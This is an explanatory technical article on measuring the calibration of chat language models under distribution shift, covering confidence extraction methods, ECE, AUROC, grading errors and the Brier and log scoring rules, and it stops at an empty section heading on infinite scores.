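# Measuring the calibration of instruction-tuned language models under distribution shift with the Brier score and log-likelihood scores

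## Calibration, chat models and distribution shift

Calibration is how closely a forecaster's probabilities match how often the forecast events happen. When a well-calibrated weather service forecasts a 30% chance of rain, it rains about 30% of the time. Meteorologists and psychologists studied calibration in human forecasters long before researchers studied it in chat models, the AI systems that answer questions in conversation. A chat model can attach a probability to an answer by stating a number or through the probabilities it computes while producing text. Distribution shift is a change in the kind of question a model receives, such as from school science to contract law. A model can be well calibrated on the kind of question its developers tuned it on but badly calibrated on other kinds.

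### Confidence, outcome and calibration

Every probability forecast pairs two numbers. The confidence, $p$, is the probability between 0 and 1 that the model assigns to some event. The outcome, $y$, is 1 if the event occurs and 0 if it does not. When a model answers a factual question, the event is usually "this answer is right"; when it predicts something in the world, the event might be a patient developing a disease within ten years. Writing $P$ and $Y$ for the confidence and outcome of a randomly drawn case, a model is calibrated if

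$$\mathbb{E}[Y \mid P = p] = p \quad \text{for every } p \text{ it uses.}$$

Since $Y$ is always 0 or 1, its expected value is the share of cases in which it is 1. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) gives the standard illustration that, of 100 predictions with confidence 0.8, 80 should be right. This is an average, and the count varies by chance with a standard deviation of about four, so 76 right answers would be no evidence that the model is miscalibrated.

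The expectation is taken over a population of questions, so calibration depends on both the model and the question set. Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, tested 11 models on six question sets and asked each model to write out its confidence. Average confidence was 88% and average accuracy was 79%, so the models were overconfident by nine points overall. But nearly all of them were underconfident on science trivia and SAT reading-comprehension questions, while they were overconfident on logic puzzles from the law-school admission test. Someone using one of these models for a single kind of work therefore learns little from the nine-point average.

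### Discrimination

A model can be calibrated even if its confidence carries no information about individual answers. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026) point out in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* that a model is perfectly calibrated if it gets 70% of a question set right and attaches a confidence of 0.7 to every answer. Kumar, Liang and Ma (2019) make the same point in *Verified Uncertainty Calibration* with a classifier that outputs 0.5 for every picture in a collection of half dogs and half cats. In both examples, the number correctly describes the whole set but doesn't help anyone decide which answers to double-check.

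Now take another model that also gets 70 of 100 answers right, but assigns a confidence of 0.9 to 50 of its answers and 0.5 to the other 50. Of the answers at 0.9, 45 are right, and of those at 0.5, 25 are right. This model is calibrated too, and a user with limited time can check the 0.5 answers first. Unlike the constant model, it also has discrimination, meaning that it tends to assign higher confidence to right answers than to wrong ones.

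The usual measure of discrimination is the AUROC, short for "area under the receiver operating characteristic curve". Despite the name, it has a simple meaning. Draw one right answer and one wrong answer at random, with confidences $p^+$ and $p^-$. Then

$$\text{AUROC} = \Pr(p^+ > p^-) + \tfrac{1}{2}\Pr(p^+ = p^-).$$

An AUROC of 1 means that every right answer has higher confidence than every wrong one, and 0.5 means no discrimination. The constant model scores 0.5 because every pair is a tie. The 0.9/0.5 model has 70 × 30 = 2,100 pairs of a right and a wrong answer. The right answer has the higher confidence in 1,125 of them and ties in 850, which gives an AUROC of about 0.74 when each tie counts as half. Ties matter for chat models because these models often repeat the same few confidence values. Dai and Wang (2026), in *Beyond 0–100*, asked six models for a confidence from 0 to 100 and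 found that each model's three most common values covered 78% to 92% of its responses.

AUROC depends only on the order of the confidences. If 0.9 is changed to 0.99 and 0.5 to 0.95 in the example, the AUROC stays at 0.74, although half the answers now have 95% confidence and only 50% of those are correct.

Poor calibration can change medical decisions even when a model ranks patients well. *Calibration* (Van Calster, McLernon and colleagues, 2019) describes two models that predict a person's ten-year risk of cardiovascular disease, which other researchers had compared on 2 million British patients. The models' AUROCs were almost identical, 0.771 for QRISK2-2011 and 0.776 for NICE Framingham, but NICE Framingham overestimated risk. At the customary treatment threshold of 20%, it would select 206 of every 1,000 men aged 35 to 74 for treatment, nearly twice the 110 that the well-calibrated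 QRISK2 would select.

### Expected calibration error

The most common measure of miscalibration is the expected calibration error, or ECE. In principle it is the average distance between confidence and the true frequency at that confidence, $\mathbb{E}\big[\,|\mathbb{E}[Y \mid P] - P|\,\big]$. A finite test rarely contains enough answers at exactly 0.83 to estimate the frequency there, so researchers sort the $n$ answers into $M$ bins by confidence, often ten or fifteen of equal width, and compute

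$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{n_m}{n}\,\big|\text{acc}_m - \text{conf}_m\big|,$$

where $n_m$ is the number of answers in bin $m$, $\text{acc}_m$ the share of them that are right and $\text{conf}_m$ their average confidence. The 0.9/0.5 model has an ECE of 0. After the change to 0.99 and 0.95, all 100 answers fall into the top tenth of the scale, with an average confidence of 0.97 and an accuracy of 0.70, and the ECE is 0.27.

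ECE is easy to read but has serious weaknesses, the worst of which is probably its dependence on the bins. For example, a bin from 0.8 to 0.9 might hold 100 answers with confidence 0.81, of which 95 are right, and 100 with confidence 0.89, of which 75 are right. Average confidence and accuracy are both 0.85, so the bin contributes nothing to the ECE. If the bin is split at 0.85, each half has a gap of 0.14 between confidence and accuracy. Kumar and colleagues prove that this kind of averaging can hide error but not create it, and that in a contrived case it can hide an error of nearly 0.5. In practice, for an image classifier whose confidences they had already corrected, they measured a calibration error of about 0.02 with 15 bins, but finer bins showed that the real error was at least twice that.

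Using many narrow bins does not solve the problem, because each bin then holds fewer answers and its measured accuracy is noisier. A perfectly calibrated model with 100 answers at confidence 0.8 will show an average gap of about 0.03 between confidence and accuracy by chance, and with 25 answers the average gap is about 0.06. ECE takes the absolute value of each gap, so these chance errors add up instead of cancelling. Nixon, Dusenberry and Jerfel (2019), in *Measuring Calibration in Deep Learning*, recommend bins that adapt to where the confidences lie, which makes the ranking of models more stable. However, *A Ranking Approach for Measuring Calibration* (2026) notes that no estimator can reliably recover the true squared calibration error from a finite sample without assumptions about how accuracy varies with confidence.

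Chat models' confidences cluster on round numbers, which makes ECE more sensitive to binning, since a small move of a bin's edge can reassign a large share of the answers. Dai and Wang computed the ECE of OpenAI's GPT-5.2 on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects. Using the same answers and confidences throughout, they got 0.082, 0.095 and 0.102 with 10, 15 and 20 equal-width bins, and 0.051 with ten bins that each held the same number of answers. A twofold difference between two published ECEs may therefore come entirely from the binning.

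A constant forecast can also bring ECE close to zero. *JUCAL* (2026) gives the example of a classifier that always outputs the overall class frequencies and gets a perfect ECE. A constant confidence gets a low ECE even more easily when accuracy is high. A model that answers 97% of questions correctly and always reports a confidence of 1 has an ECE of only 0.03, but its confidence doesn't help identify the errors. Reporting AUROC alongside ECE shows the problem in both cases. The Brier score and the log score need no bins and give a worse value to an uninformative constant than to a calibrated forecast that discriminates.

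ECE also doesn't show whether a model is overconfident or underconfident, since either can produce an ECE of 0.10. Michael and colleagues therefore report overconfidence separately, as average confidence minus accuracy.

### From base model to chat model

A chat model, or instruction-tuned model, starts as a base model, a neural network that developers train on a very large body of text to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word). Given a question, a base model may continue the text with an answer or with more questions. Post-training teaches it to respond to instructions. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to post-training, describes the usual sequence. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate demonstrations that pair an instruction with a good response. In preference tuning, people compare pairs of the model's answers, and training shifts the model towards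 the answers they prefer. Many developers then add reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a program checks, for example, whether a mathematical answer is correct. The developers of OLMo 2 7B, an open model, released a copy after each stage, and *Represented but misread* (2026) uses these copies to follow the effects of post-training stage by stage. Base models are trained only to assign probabilities to the next token, whereas post-training mostly aims at responses that people like or a program accepts. There is evidence that this often damages calibration even as accuracy improves.

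### In-domain tests and held-out domains

Post-training and any later correction of a model's confidence use data from particular sources. An in-domain test uses new questions from those sources. A held-out domain is a dataset, subject or task that developers kept out of tuning, and researchers often call a test on it "out-of-distribution".

*Do Not Train Away Uncertainty* (2026) uses a typical design. It tunes Llama3-8B, a small open model, on the easy part of a collection of school science questions, then measures calibration on the hard part, on another science dataset and on common-sense questions. *CALIBER* (2026) covers a larger shift, training on mathematics and testing on graduate-level science and general trivia. Held-out results are hard to compare without knowing how far each held-out domain is from the tuning data.

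Suppose a model has been tuned on school science. On an in-domain test, it gives 100 answers with 80% confidence in each, and 80 are right. On a contract law test, it gives another 100 answers with the same confidence, but only 50 are right. The gap between confidence and accuracy is zero on the first test and 30 points on the second. Pooling the tests would give 130 right answers out of 200 and a gap of 15 points, which describes neither domain. AUROC does not reflect the change, because all the confidences are equal and it is therefore 0.5 on both tests.

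The model is miscalibrated on contract law because its confidence stayed the same while its accuracy fell. The drop in accuracy alone would not be a calibration failure. Contract law may be harder for this model, and it would have remained calibrated if it had given those answers a confidence of 50%. In-domain ECE cannot be used to predict this failure, because a model that assesses each question and a model that has only learned the average accuracy of its tuning domain can both score perfectly. Testing on a different domain distinguishes the two.

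Clinical prediction has the same problem with much simpler models. Van Calster and colleagues describe a model for predicting coronary artery disease, built on data from 5,677 patients at 18 European and American centres, 31% of whom had the disease. On 4,888 patients in Innsbruck, its predicted risks were too high overall and also too extreme, even though the disease was more common there (44%). The average predicted risk automatically matches the disease rate in the data used to build such a model, so only a test on outside data could have revealed the overestimate.

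### What a wrong number costs

Poor calibration directly harms users who rely on the model's stated confidence. Suppose that checking an answer takes one hour and acting on a wrong answer wastes four. If the model states 80% confidence and is right 80% of the time, an unchecked answer wastes 0.8 hours on average, so it makes sense to skip the check. On the contract-law questions, the model also states 80% confidence, so the user again skips the check, but only half the answers are right and each unchecked answer wastes two hours on average. Over 100 answers, the user expects to lose 80 hours but loses 200, when checking every answer would have taken 100.

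Users are unlikely to notice miscalibration themselves. Mark Steyvers and colleagues found that people generally overestimate how accurate language models are (summarised in UC Irvine, 2025). *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (2026) warns that people may trust a precise confidence figure too much, even where calibration is good on average. In the experiment in *When Should I Trust This?* (2026), trust fell more after a wrong answer given with high confidence than after a right answer given with low confidence, which is some reason to prefer displays that err towards understating confidence.

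Software relies on these numbers too. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense note that in a chain of AI components, confidence can determine whether the system acts, asks a person or stops, and that one overconfident component passes its errors on to the next. They found no calibration results in the public technical reports of nine recent model families, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. Buyers who want to know whether answers given with 80% confidence are still right 80% of the time on their own questions will generally have to test this themselves.

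## How a probability is read from a chat model

Testing calibration requires a confidence for every answer. There are five common ways to get one from a chat model, and they can give very different numbers. The table illustrates this with invented numbers for one model's answer to "What is the capital of Australia?" The right answer is Canberra, though many people think it is Sydney.

| Route | What the tester reads | Confidence in Canberra |
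|---|---|---|
| Option letters | Probability of the letter B, where B is Canberra | 0.54, or 0.68 after renormalising |
| Sequence likelihood | Probability of a whole sentence that gives the answer | 0.24, or 0.79 after length normalisation |
| P(True) | Probability of "True" when the tester asks if Canberra is right | 0.81 |
| Stated confidence | A number that the model writes | 0.90 |
| Agreement | Share of ten sampled answers that mean Canberra | 0.70 |

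A claim that a model is calibrated therefore means little unless it names the route.

### Option letters

The tester shows the question with lettered options, here Sydney (A), Canberra (B), Melbourne (C) and Perth (D), and reads the model's probabilities for the next token. The model computes a raw score $z_v$ for every token $v$ in its vocabulary, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities that add up to 1:

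$$P(v \mid x) = \frac{e^{z_v}}{\sum_u e^{z_u}},$$

where $x$ is the text so far. Suppose the four letters get 0.18, 0.54, 0.06 and 0.02. They add up to only 0.80, because the other 0.20 goes to tokens such as "The", which would start a sentence. The tester can report 0.54 for Canberra or renormalise over the allowed tokens, which gives 0.54/0.80 ≈ 0.68. The same method works for "yes" and "no".

The choice between raw and renormalised probabilities matters a lot when comparing base models with chat models. Müller, Popovič and colleagues (2026), in *Semantic Calibration Prevails Where Token Confidence Fails*, tested up to 20 models on science and mathematics questions. With the prompt that worked best overall, base models put an average of 24% of their probability on the four answer letters, against 99% for instruction-tuned models. A base model's raw confidence would therefore be low even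 on easy questions. The researchers found that raw probabilities mostly reflected how well a model followed the format, rather than its general uncertainty, as they had thought they might. Renormalising is probably the better default, as long as the tester also reports how much probability the letters received.

Renormalised confidence only compares the listed options, so it adds up to 1 even if all of them are wrong. Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, found that Anthropic's large base models were well calibrated on lettered options. When they replaced the last option with "none of the above", accuracy and calibration both fell, and even the largest model chose that option too rarely. Good calibration on lettered options is therefore weak evidence that a model can judge an answer without comparing it with alternatives.

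### The likelihood of a whole answer

Without options, the tester can compute the probability of the answer text itself. For an answer $a$ made of tokens $a_1, \dots, a_n$, the sequence log-likelihood is

$$\log P(a \mid q) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \log P(a_i \mid q, a_{<i}),$$

where $q$ is the question and $a_{<i}$ the part of the answer before token $i$. Treat each word as one token, and suppose that the words of "The capital of Australia is Canberra" have probabilities 0.40, 0.90, 0.99, 0.98, 0.99 and 0.70. Their product is 0.24.

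Much of this apparent doubt is about phrasing. The model could also have answered "Canberra" (probability 0.30), "It's Canberra" (0.10) or something else with the same meaning (0.06 in all). The total for Canberra is 0.70, but no single wording has more than 0.30. *Large Language Models Must Be Taught to Know What They Don't Know* (Kapoor, Gruver and colleagues, 2024) compares this to adding a synonym of an existing option to a multiple-choice question. A sensible model would split its probability between the two, which would lower its confidence in each.

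Long answers also get lower probabilities simply because they have more tokens. The usual remedy is length normalisation, which replaces the product with the geometric mean of the token probabilities:

$$P_{\text{norm}}(a \mid q) = \exp\Big(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log P(a_i \mid q, a_{<i})\Big).$$

The reciprocal of this length-normalised score is called perplexity. The Canberra sentence now scores 0.79, but this is not the probability of any event. If "Sydney" has a probability of 0.25 as the last word, "The capital of Australia is Sydney" scores 0.66 because the predictable words in the middle raise the score, while the one-word answer "Canberra" scores only 0.30. *UNCERTAINTY-LINE* (2025) likewise warns that length normalisation can introduce a new bias. On a version of MMLU without answer choices, Kapoor and colleagues found that perplexity generally did not predict whether Llama and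 Mistral models were right.

Leaving out the normalisation does not work for long answers. Answers to graduate-level science questions averaged about 2,400 tokens in experiments by Müller and colleagues. Even if each token had a probability of 0.99, the product would be about 3 in 100 billion. They tested a more refined method that also multiplies token confidences, and its scores were close to zero for both right and wrong answers.

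"Log-likelihood" can mean either a source of confidence or a score. The sequence log-likelihood of the Canberra sentence, about −1.4, is a source of confidence, and the tester can compute it without knowing the right answer. The log score, which many papers call the negative log-likelihood, is used to evaluate a confidence once the tester knows whether the answer is right. A confidence of 0.70 from any of the five routes scores −ln 0.70 ≈ 0.36 if the answer is right and −ln 0.30 ≈ 1.20 if it is wrong.

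The two meanings are the same only when the forecast event is the exact text. *LUMOS* (2026), for example, reports the average length-normalised probability that a model gives to the reference answers. A measure like this penalises a model that would give the correct answer in different words.

### P(True)

Kadavath and colleagues avoid the problem of wording by asking the model to judge its own answer. The model first answers the question. The tester then puts the question and the answer into a new prompt, asks whether the proposed answer is (A) True or (B) False, and reads the probabilities of the two letters:

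$$P(\text{True}) = \frac{P(\text{A})}{P(\text{A}) + P(\text{B})}.$$

If the two letters have probabilities 0.62 and 0.15, P(True) is 0.62 / (0.62 + 0.15), or 0.81. The method works for anything from a one-word answer to a computer program, because the model always gives its judgement as a single token.

A model may rate its own mistakes as plausible, which makes them hard for it to detect. Without examples in the prompt, the base models in the study typically gave a P(True) near 50% and were poorly calibrated. Adding examples mainly improved calibration and improved AUROC much less. Showing the model five of its own sampled answers before asking about one of them also helped, though less for code and worked mathematics than for short answers.

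Chat models tend to fail in the opposite direction. Müller and colleagues found that many gave nearly every answer a P(True) close to 1, with no meaningful relation to whether the answer was right. They attribute this to instruction-tuned models putting almost all their probability on one letter, which affects P(True) because it is itself a letter probability.

### Stated confidence

The tester can also ask the model to write a probability, which works even if the developer hides the token probabilities. *From Entropy to Calibrated Uncertainty* (2026) uses a two-step prompt. The model first gives a short answer without hedging. It then sees the question and answer again, considers why the answer might be right or wrong, and writes the probability, between 0 and 1, that it is wrong. The tester subtracts this number from 1 to get the model's confidence, which is 0.90 in the Australian example.

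When a chat model states its confidence as a number, that number is generated text, so it need not match any of the model's token probabilities. Chat models mostly write a few high values, as Dai and Wang found. Müller and colleagues collected 685,000 answers from 12 instruction-tuned and reasoning models, and most of the stated confidences were high. For the instruction-tuned models, they saw no correlation between stated confidence and accuracy. OpenAI's gpt-oss reasoning models did somewhat better on the hardest questions. If a model states the same confidence for every answer, adjusting the numbers afterwards cannot make them distinguish right answers from wrong ones.

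Stated confidence can be very badly calibrated on very hard questions. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested ten models on Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of expert-level questions, in *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* GPT-4.1 mini stated an average confidence of 91% and had an ECE of 0.84. Gemini 3 Flash stated 89% and had an ECE of 0.50.

The same experiment tested whether models act on their stated confidence. A right answer earned one point, abstaining earned nothing, and a wrong answer lost $\lambda$ points. With confidence $p$, answering has an expected value of $p - \lambda(1-p)$, which is at least zero only if $p \ge \lambda/(1+\lambda)$. That threshold is 91% for a penalty of 10 and 99% for a penalty of 100, but the models almost never abstained at any penalty. When the researchers made the models' choices for them by applying the threshold to the stated confidences,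 every model scored better. They take this as a sign that the confidences are often useful. The evidence from this exam is weak, because the improved scores were all still negative and abstaining every time would have earned zero.

### Agreement among samples

To measure agreement, the tester asks the model the same question several times, sampling each token at random according to its probability. The tester then groups answers that have the same meaning, and the confidence is the share of answers in the largest group. If seven of ten answers mean Canberra, two mean Sydney and one means Melbourne, the confidence is 0.70.

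Answers that mean the same thing have to be grouped together even if their wording differs. If four of the seven answers are "Canberra", two are the full sentence and one is "It's Canberra", counting only identical texts would give 0.40. *Self-Consistency via Marginal Sharpening* (2026) describes this splitting of support as a weakness of exact voting.

Agreement among sampled answers gives a rough estimate of the 0.70 total across wordings, with a standard error of about 0.14 for ten samples and 0.06 for fifty. The estimate also depends on the temperature, a setting that divides the raw scores before the softmax. Low temperatures concentrate probability on the most likely tokens. At zero the model always gives the same answer, so, as Kapoor and colleagues point out, its confidence measured by agreement is always 1.

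Müller and colleagues compared four methods on long answers and found that only agreement among a model's answers was well calibrated. This method required ten answers per prompt, and they list three ways it can fail. A model may make the same mistake every time, a question may have several valid readings, and the grouping step may merge different answers or split equivalent ones.

Evidence on discrimination is mixed. Kapoor and colleagues found that sampling could give good calibration but discriminated very weakly between right and wrong answers. *The Cost of Reasoning* (Welch, Konuk and Smith, 2026) studied models that answer questions about images and scored discrimination with a ranking measure on which 0 is random and 1 is perfect. When an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model answered visual mathematics questions directly, agreement scored 0.35 and sequence probability 0.43. When the model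 reasoned first, agreement rose to 0.68 and sequence probability fell to 0.22. Agreement may therefore be most useful for models that reason before answering.

### When calibration over tokens carries over to meanings

Base models learn by minimising the log score of their next-token predictions, which gives them a direct incentive to be calibrated over tokens. Their training includes no such target for meanings. Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, set out to explain when calibration carries over anyway. They use a function $B$ that maps each answer text to its meaning, and add up the probabilities of all texts with meaning $m$:

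$$P(m \mid q) = \sum_{a:\,B(a)=m} P(a \mid q).$$

The largest of these totals is the model's semantic confidence, estimated by agreement among 50 samples. A model is semantically calibrated if this confidence matches how often its most common answer is right.

Suppose a base model has a semantic confidence of 70% on some questions but is right on only 60% of them. It could reduce its loss by lowering the probability of every wording of its most common answer to each question by a little. If that adjustment is easy to learn, the model should already have learned it during training. The paper proves that a model is perfectly calibrated in this sense exactly when no adjustment of this kind would reduce its loss.

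The rest of the argument is partly conjecture and depends on two assumptions. The first is that training finds the adjustments that are easy to learn. The second is that this adjustment is easy to learn when the model can predict what its answers will mean before it writes anything. The model needs this prediction because it writes one token at a time. To make the answer Canberra less likely in every wording, it has to change the probability of starting with "The" according to how sentences that start with "The" will end.

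The theory predicts semantic calibration for base models that give short answers. It makes no such prediction for models trained on preferences or rewards, because that training doesn't minimise the log score. It also makes no such prediction for models that reason at length, because they can't predict their final answers before generating the reasoning.

More than 650 tests on trivia and mathematics largely confirmed this. Nearly all the base models were well calibrated when they answered in a word or a sentence, while many instruction-tuned models were overconfident. Base models that reasoned through school mathematics problems were underconfident, because their most common answer was almost always right but appeared in too small a share of the samples.

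Müller and colleagues present their result as an extension of this work, but they found agreement well calibrated in instruction-tuned models that reason at length, where Nakkiran and colleagues often found miscalibration. Measurement may explain part of the difference. Müller's main comparison of methods uses the correlation between confidence and accuracy across bins, which would still be 1 for a model that was 20 points overconfident at every level. On multiple-choice questions, they also had models judge each option separately, so agreement there was about a yes-or-no judgement. Agreement looks like the best starting point for a chat model, but its calibration still needs testing in each domain.

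### Confidence before and after reasoning

When a model reasons before answering, the tester has to decide when to read its confidence. As *CALIBER* points out, the two moments call for different probabilities:

$$P(\text{correct} \mid q) \quad\text{and}\quad P(\text{correct} \mid q, r, a),$$

where $r$ is the reasoning and $a$ the answer it led to. Before reasoning, the event is that the model will solve the problem on whatever attempt it makes. Afterwards, the event is that this particular answer is right.

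Suppose a model solves a mathematics problem on 60% of its attempts. Its confidence before an attempt should be 0.6. After an attempt, its confidence might be 0.9 if the attempt is in the half that look sound and 0.3 if it is in the other half. These average 0.6, so both kinds of confidence can be calibrated even though they differ on every attempt. Kadavath's team also trained models to predict the probability of success before an attempt, from the question alone, and called it P(IK), for "I know". Comparing one model's P(IK) with another's P(True) would compare forecasts of different events.

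Token probabilities are especially misleading after reasoning. *Language Model Uncertainty Quantification with Attention Chain* (2025) defines confidence in a final answer by summing over every reasoning text the model might have written:

$$P(a \mid q) = \sum_r P(r \mid q)\,P(a \mid q, r).$$

Reading the answer tokens after one reasoning text gives only $P(a \mid q, r)$ for that text. Suppose seven of ten reasoning texts conclude that the capital is Canberra, two that it is Sydney and one that it is Melbourne. Each final answer repeats the conclusion just above it, so its tokens might have a probability of 0.99. The model's uncertainty is over which reasoning it will produce, and that reasoning is already fixed when the answer tokens are read. Agreement across samples captures this uncertainty because each sample has its own reasoning.

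Welch and colleagues tested this explanation by hiding the answer wherever it appeared in the reasoning and recomputing the probability of the same final answer. On 3,900 questions about images, their ranking measure for sequence probability rose from 0.14 to 0.48, close to the 0.50 the model achieved without reasoning. Hiding the same number of random tokens raised it only to 0.21. On mathematics questions, hiding random tokens made the ranking much worse, so hiding tokens can damage the reasoning.

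Text-only models show a similar effect. *Multiple Choice Questions* (2025) reports that reasoning before answering raised models' confidence in the option they chose, and raised it more when that option was wrong. The size of the effect varies by model. Müller and colleagues found that gpt-oss and Mistral's Magistral settled on one option early and gave it a probability close to 1, whereas DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3 models compared several options and kept their probabilities more spread out.

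### Errors in grading

Every calibration test also needs a grader to decide whether each answer is right, and the grader's mistakes can look like miscalibration. Suppose it rejects a share $\alpha$ of right answers and accepts a share $\beta$ of wrong ones, whatever the model's confidence. A perfectly calibrated model with confidence $p$ will then have a measured accuracy of

$$(1-\alpha)\,p + \beta\,(1-p).$$

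A strict grader that requires an exact text match might reject 10% of right answers, such as "Canberra, ACT" where the answer key has "Canberra". A calibrated model's answers at 90% confidence would then be marked right only 81% of the time, and the model would look overconfident. A lenient grader that accepts 20% of wrong answers would raise measured accuracy from 50% to 60% and make the model look underconfident. Adding questions doesn't remove either error.

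Many researchers now use a second language model to check whether an answer means the same as the reference. Kapoor and colleagues compared such grades with human grades and judged them a cheap and effective substitute. Müller and colleagues had three models grade the same 10,000 answers, and all three agreed on 97.7% of them. This agreement is stronger evidence of consistency than of accuracy, since graders can share mistakes and one of the three had written the answers.

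The grader's error rates may change under distribution shift. A grader that is reliable on one-word trivia answers might reject many correct paragraphs about contract law. The model would then appear to lose its calibration on the new domain even if its confidence still matched its true accuracy. The simplest way to detect changes in the grader's error rates is to check a sample of grades by hand in each domain.

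## The Brier score and the log score

A scoring rule turns each answer's confidence and grade into a number, and the average over all answers is the model's score. Glenn Brier of the US Weather Bureau proposed the Brier score in 1950 because forecasters were gaming their scores. In *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* (Brier, 1950), he complained that it was often easier to work out how different forecasts would score than to analyse the weather. He wanted a score that gave forecasters no reason to report anything except what they believed. The statistician I. J. Good had a similar aim in a 1951 lecture, published in 1952 and later reprinted as *Rational Decisions* (Good, 1992). He suggested a way to encourage accurate probability estimates, which became the log score, and connected it with information theory.

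### Definitions

For $n$ answers with confidences $p_i$ and outcomes $y_i$, the two scores are

$$\text{Brier} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(p_i - y_i)^2, \qquad \text{Log} = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big[y_i \ln p_i + (1-y_i)\ln(1-p_i)\big].$$

Lower is better for both scores. In the log score, one of the two terms in the brackets is always zero, so each answer contributes the negative logarithm of the probability the model assigned to the actual outcome. An answer with 80% confidence adds 0.04 to the Brier sum and 0.22 to the log sum if it is right. If it is wrong, it adds 0.64 to the Brier sum and 1.61 to the log sum. A model that always reports 0.5 gets a Brier score of 0.25 and a log score of 0.69 whatever the outcomes, so these values are useful benchmarks.

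Conventions vary between papers. Logarithms to base 2 give the score in bits, which makes it 1.44 times as large as the values above. *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* (Gneiting and Raftery, 2005), the standard review of the theory, treats scores as rewards, so the signs are reversed and higher is better.

If the model gives a probability to each of $k$ options, and option $c$ is correct, a single question scores

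$$\text{Brier}_k = \sum_{j=1}^{k}(p_j - y_j)^2, \qquad \text{Log}_k = -\ln p_c,$$

where $y_j$ is 1 for the correct option and 0 for the others. This is Brier's original formula, and it runs from 0 to 2, whereas the yes-or-no version runs from 0 to 1. With two options it gives exactly twice the yes-or-no value, because it counts the same error once for each option. Brier's own example of ten rain forecasts scored 0.19, which would be 0.095 on the yes-or-no scale. The difference can easily mislead a reader. A Brier score of 0.30 is worse than always reporting 0.5 on the yes-or-no scale, but on a four-option exam, where equal probabilities for all options score 0.75, it is much better than guessing.

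The two versions also evaluate different forecasts. In the question about Australia's capital, the renormalised letter probabilities were 0.225 for Sydney, 0.675 for Canberra, 0.075 for Melbourne and 0.025 for Perth. The tester can score all four numbers or, in the yes-or-no version, only the 0.675 as a confidence that Canberra is right. Since Canberra is right, the log score is 0.39 either way, and the Brier score is 0.16 for the four numbers and 0.11 for the single confidence. If Sydney had been right, the log score would have been 1.49 for the four numbers, based on the 0.225 for Sydney, and 1.12 for the single confidence, based on the 0.325 probability that Canberra is wrong. Tests of stated confidence mostly use the yes-or-no version because the model writes only one number.

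### Why honest probabilities score best

Suppose an event has true probability $p$ and a forecaster reports $q$. A scoring rule is proper if no report has a better expected score than $q = p$, and strictly proper if every other report has a worse one.

Some natural ways of scoring forecasts are not strictly proper. If the score were the distance $|q - y|$, where lower is better, a forecaster who knew that an event had a 70% chance would expect 0.42 from reporting 0.7 but 0.30 from reporting 1, and so would do better by exaggerating. Gneiting and Raftery show that a score equal to the probability placed on what happened has the same defect. Accuracy is proper but not strictly proper, since a model that picks the more likely answer gets the same accuracy whether its confidence is 0.51 or 0.99.

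For the Brier score, the outcome is 1 with probability $p$ and 0 with probability $1-p$, so the expected score is

$$p(1-q)^2 + (1-p)q^2 = q^2 - 2pq + p = (q-p)^2 + p(1-p).$$

The forecaster has no control over $p(1-p)$. The other term is zero when $q = p$ and positive for every other report, so the Brier score is strictly proper.

The expected log score is

$$-p\ln q - (1-p)\ln(1-q) = H(p) + D(p\,\|\,q),$$

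where $H(p) = -p\ln p - (1-p)\ln(1-p)$ is the entropy of the event, a measure of how unpredictable it is, and

$$D(p\,\|\,q) = p\ln\frac{p}{q} + (1-p)\ln\frac{1-p}{1-q}$$

is the Kullback–Leibler divergence from $p$ to $q$. To see that the divergence is never negative, take $p$ strictly between 0 and 1 and use the fact that $\ln x \le x - 1$, with equality only at $x = 1$:

$$-D(p\,\|\,q) = p\ln\frac{q}{p} + (1-p)\ln\frac{1-q}{1-p} \le (q-p) + (p-q) = 0.$$

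Equality holds only when $q = p$. If $p$ is 1, the divergence is $-\ln q$, which is zero only when $q$ is 1, and the case of $p = 0$ is similar. The log score is therefore strictly proper too. With several options, misreporting raises the expected penalty by $\sum_j (q_j - p_j)^2$ under the Brier score and by $\sum_j p_j \ln(p_j/q_j)$ under the log score.

The terms $p(1-p)$ and $H(p)$ mean that even a perfect forecaster has a positive expected score on uncertain events. A calibrated model with 80% confidence in every answer has an expected Brier score of 0.16 and an expected log score of 0.50. A higher score on a new domain may therefore mean only that the questions are harder.

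Propriety concerns expected scores, so an overconfident forecaster can still get a better score by luck. Suppose that ten answers each have a 70% chance of being right. A model that reports 1 for all of them will get a better Brier score than one that reports 0.7 if at most one answer is wrong, which happens about 15% of the time. With 100 answers, the model that reports 1 gets the better score in fewer than one in a thousand tests.

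### What a wrong answer costs

The two scores differ most on confident mistakes.

| Confidence in the answer | Brier, if wrong | Log, if wrong | Brier, if right | Log, if right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.69 | 0.25 | 0.69 |
| 0.9 | 0.81 | 2.30 | 0.01 | 0.11 |
| 0.99 | 0.98 | 4.61 | 0.0001 | 0.01 |
| 0.999 | 0.998 | 6.91 | 0.000001 | 0.001 |
| 1 | 1 | infinite | 0 | 0 |

The Brier penalty for a wrong answer is only 23% larger at 0.999 confidence than at 0.9, but the log penalty is three times as large. Each additional nine in the confidence adds 2.30 to the log penalty, which has no upper limit, whereas the Brier penalty never exceeds 1.

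The log score also penalizes overconfidence more than underconfidence when confidence is near 1. Suppose that a model's answers are right 95% of the time. Reporting a confidence of 0.999 is 0.049 too high, and reporting 0.901 is 0.049 too low. Both errors raise the expected Brier score by 0.0024. The overconfident report worsens the expected log score by 0.148 and the underconfident one by 0.016, so the penalty for overconfidence is about nine times as large. Whether that is appropriate depends on how people use the confidences.

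### Infinite scores and clipping

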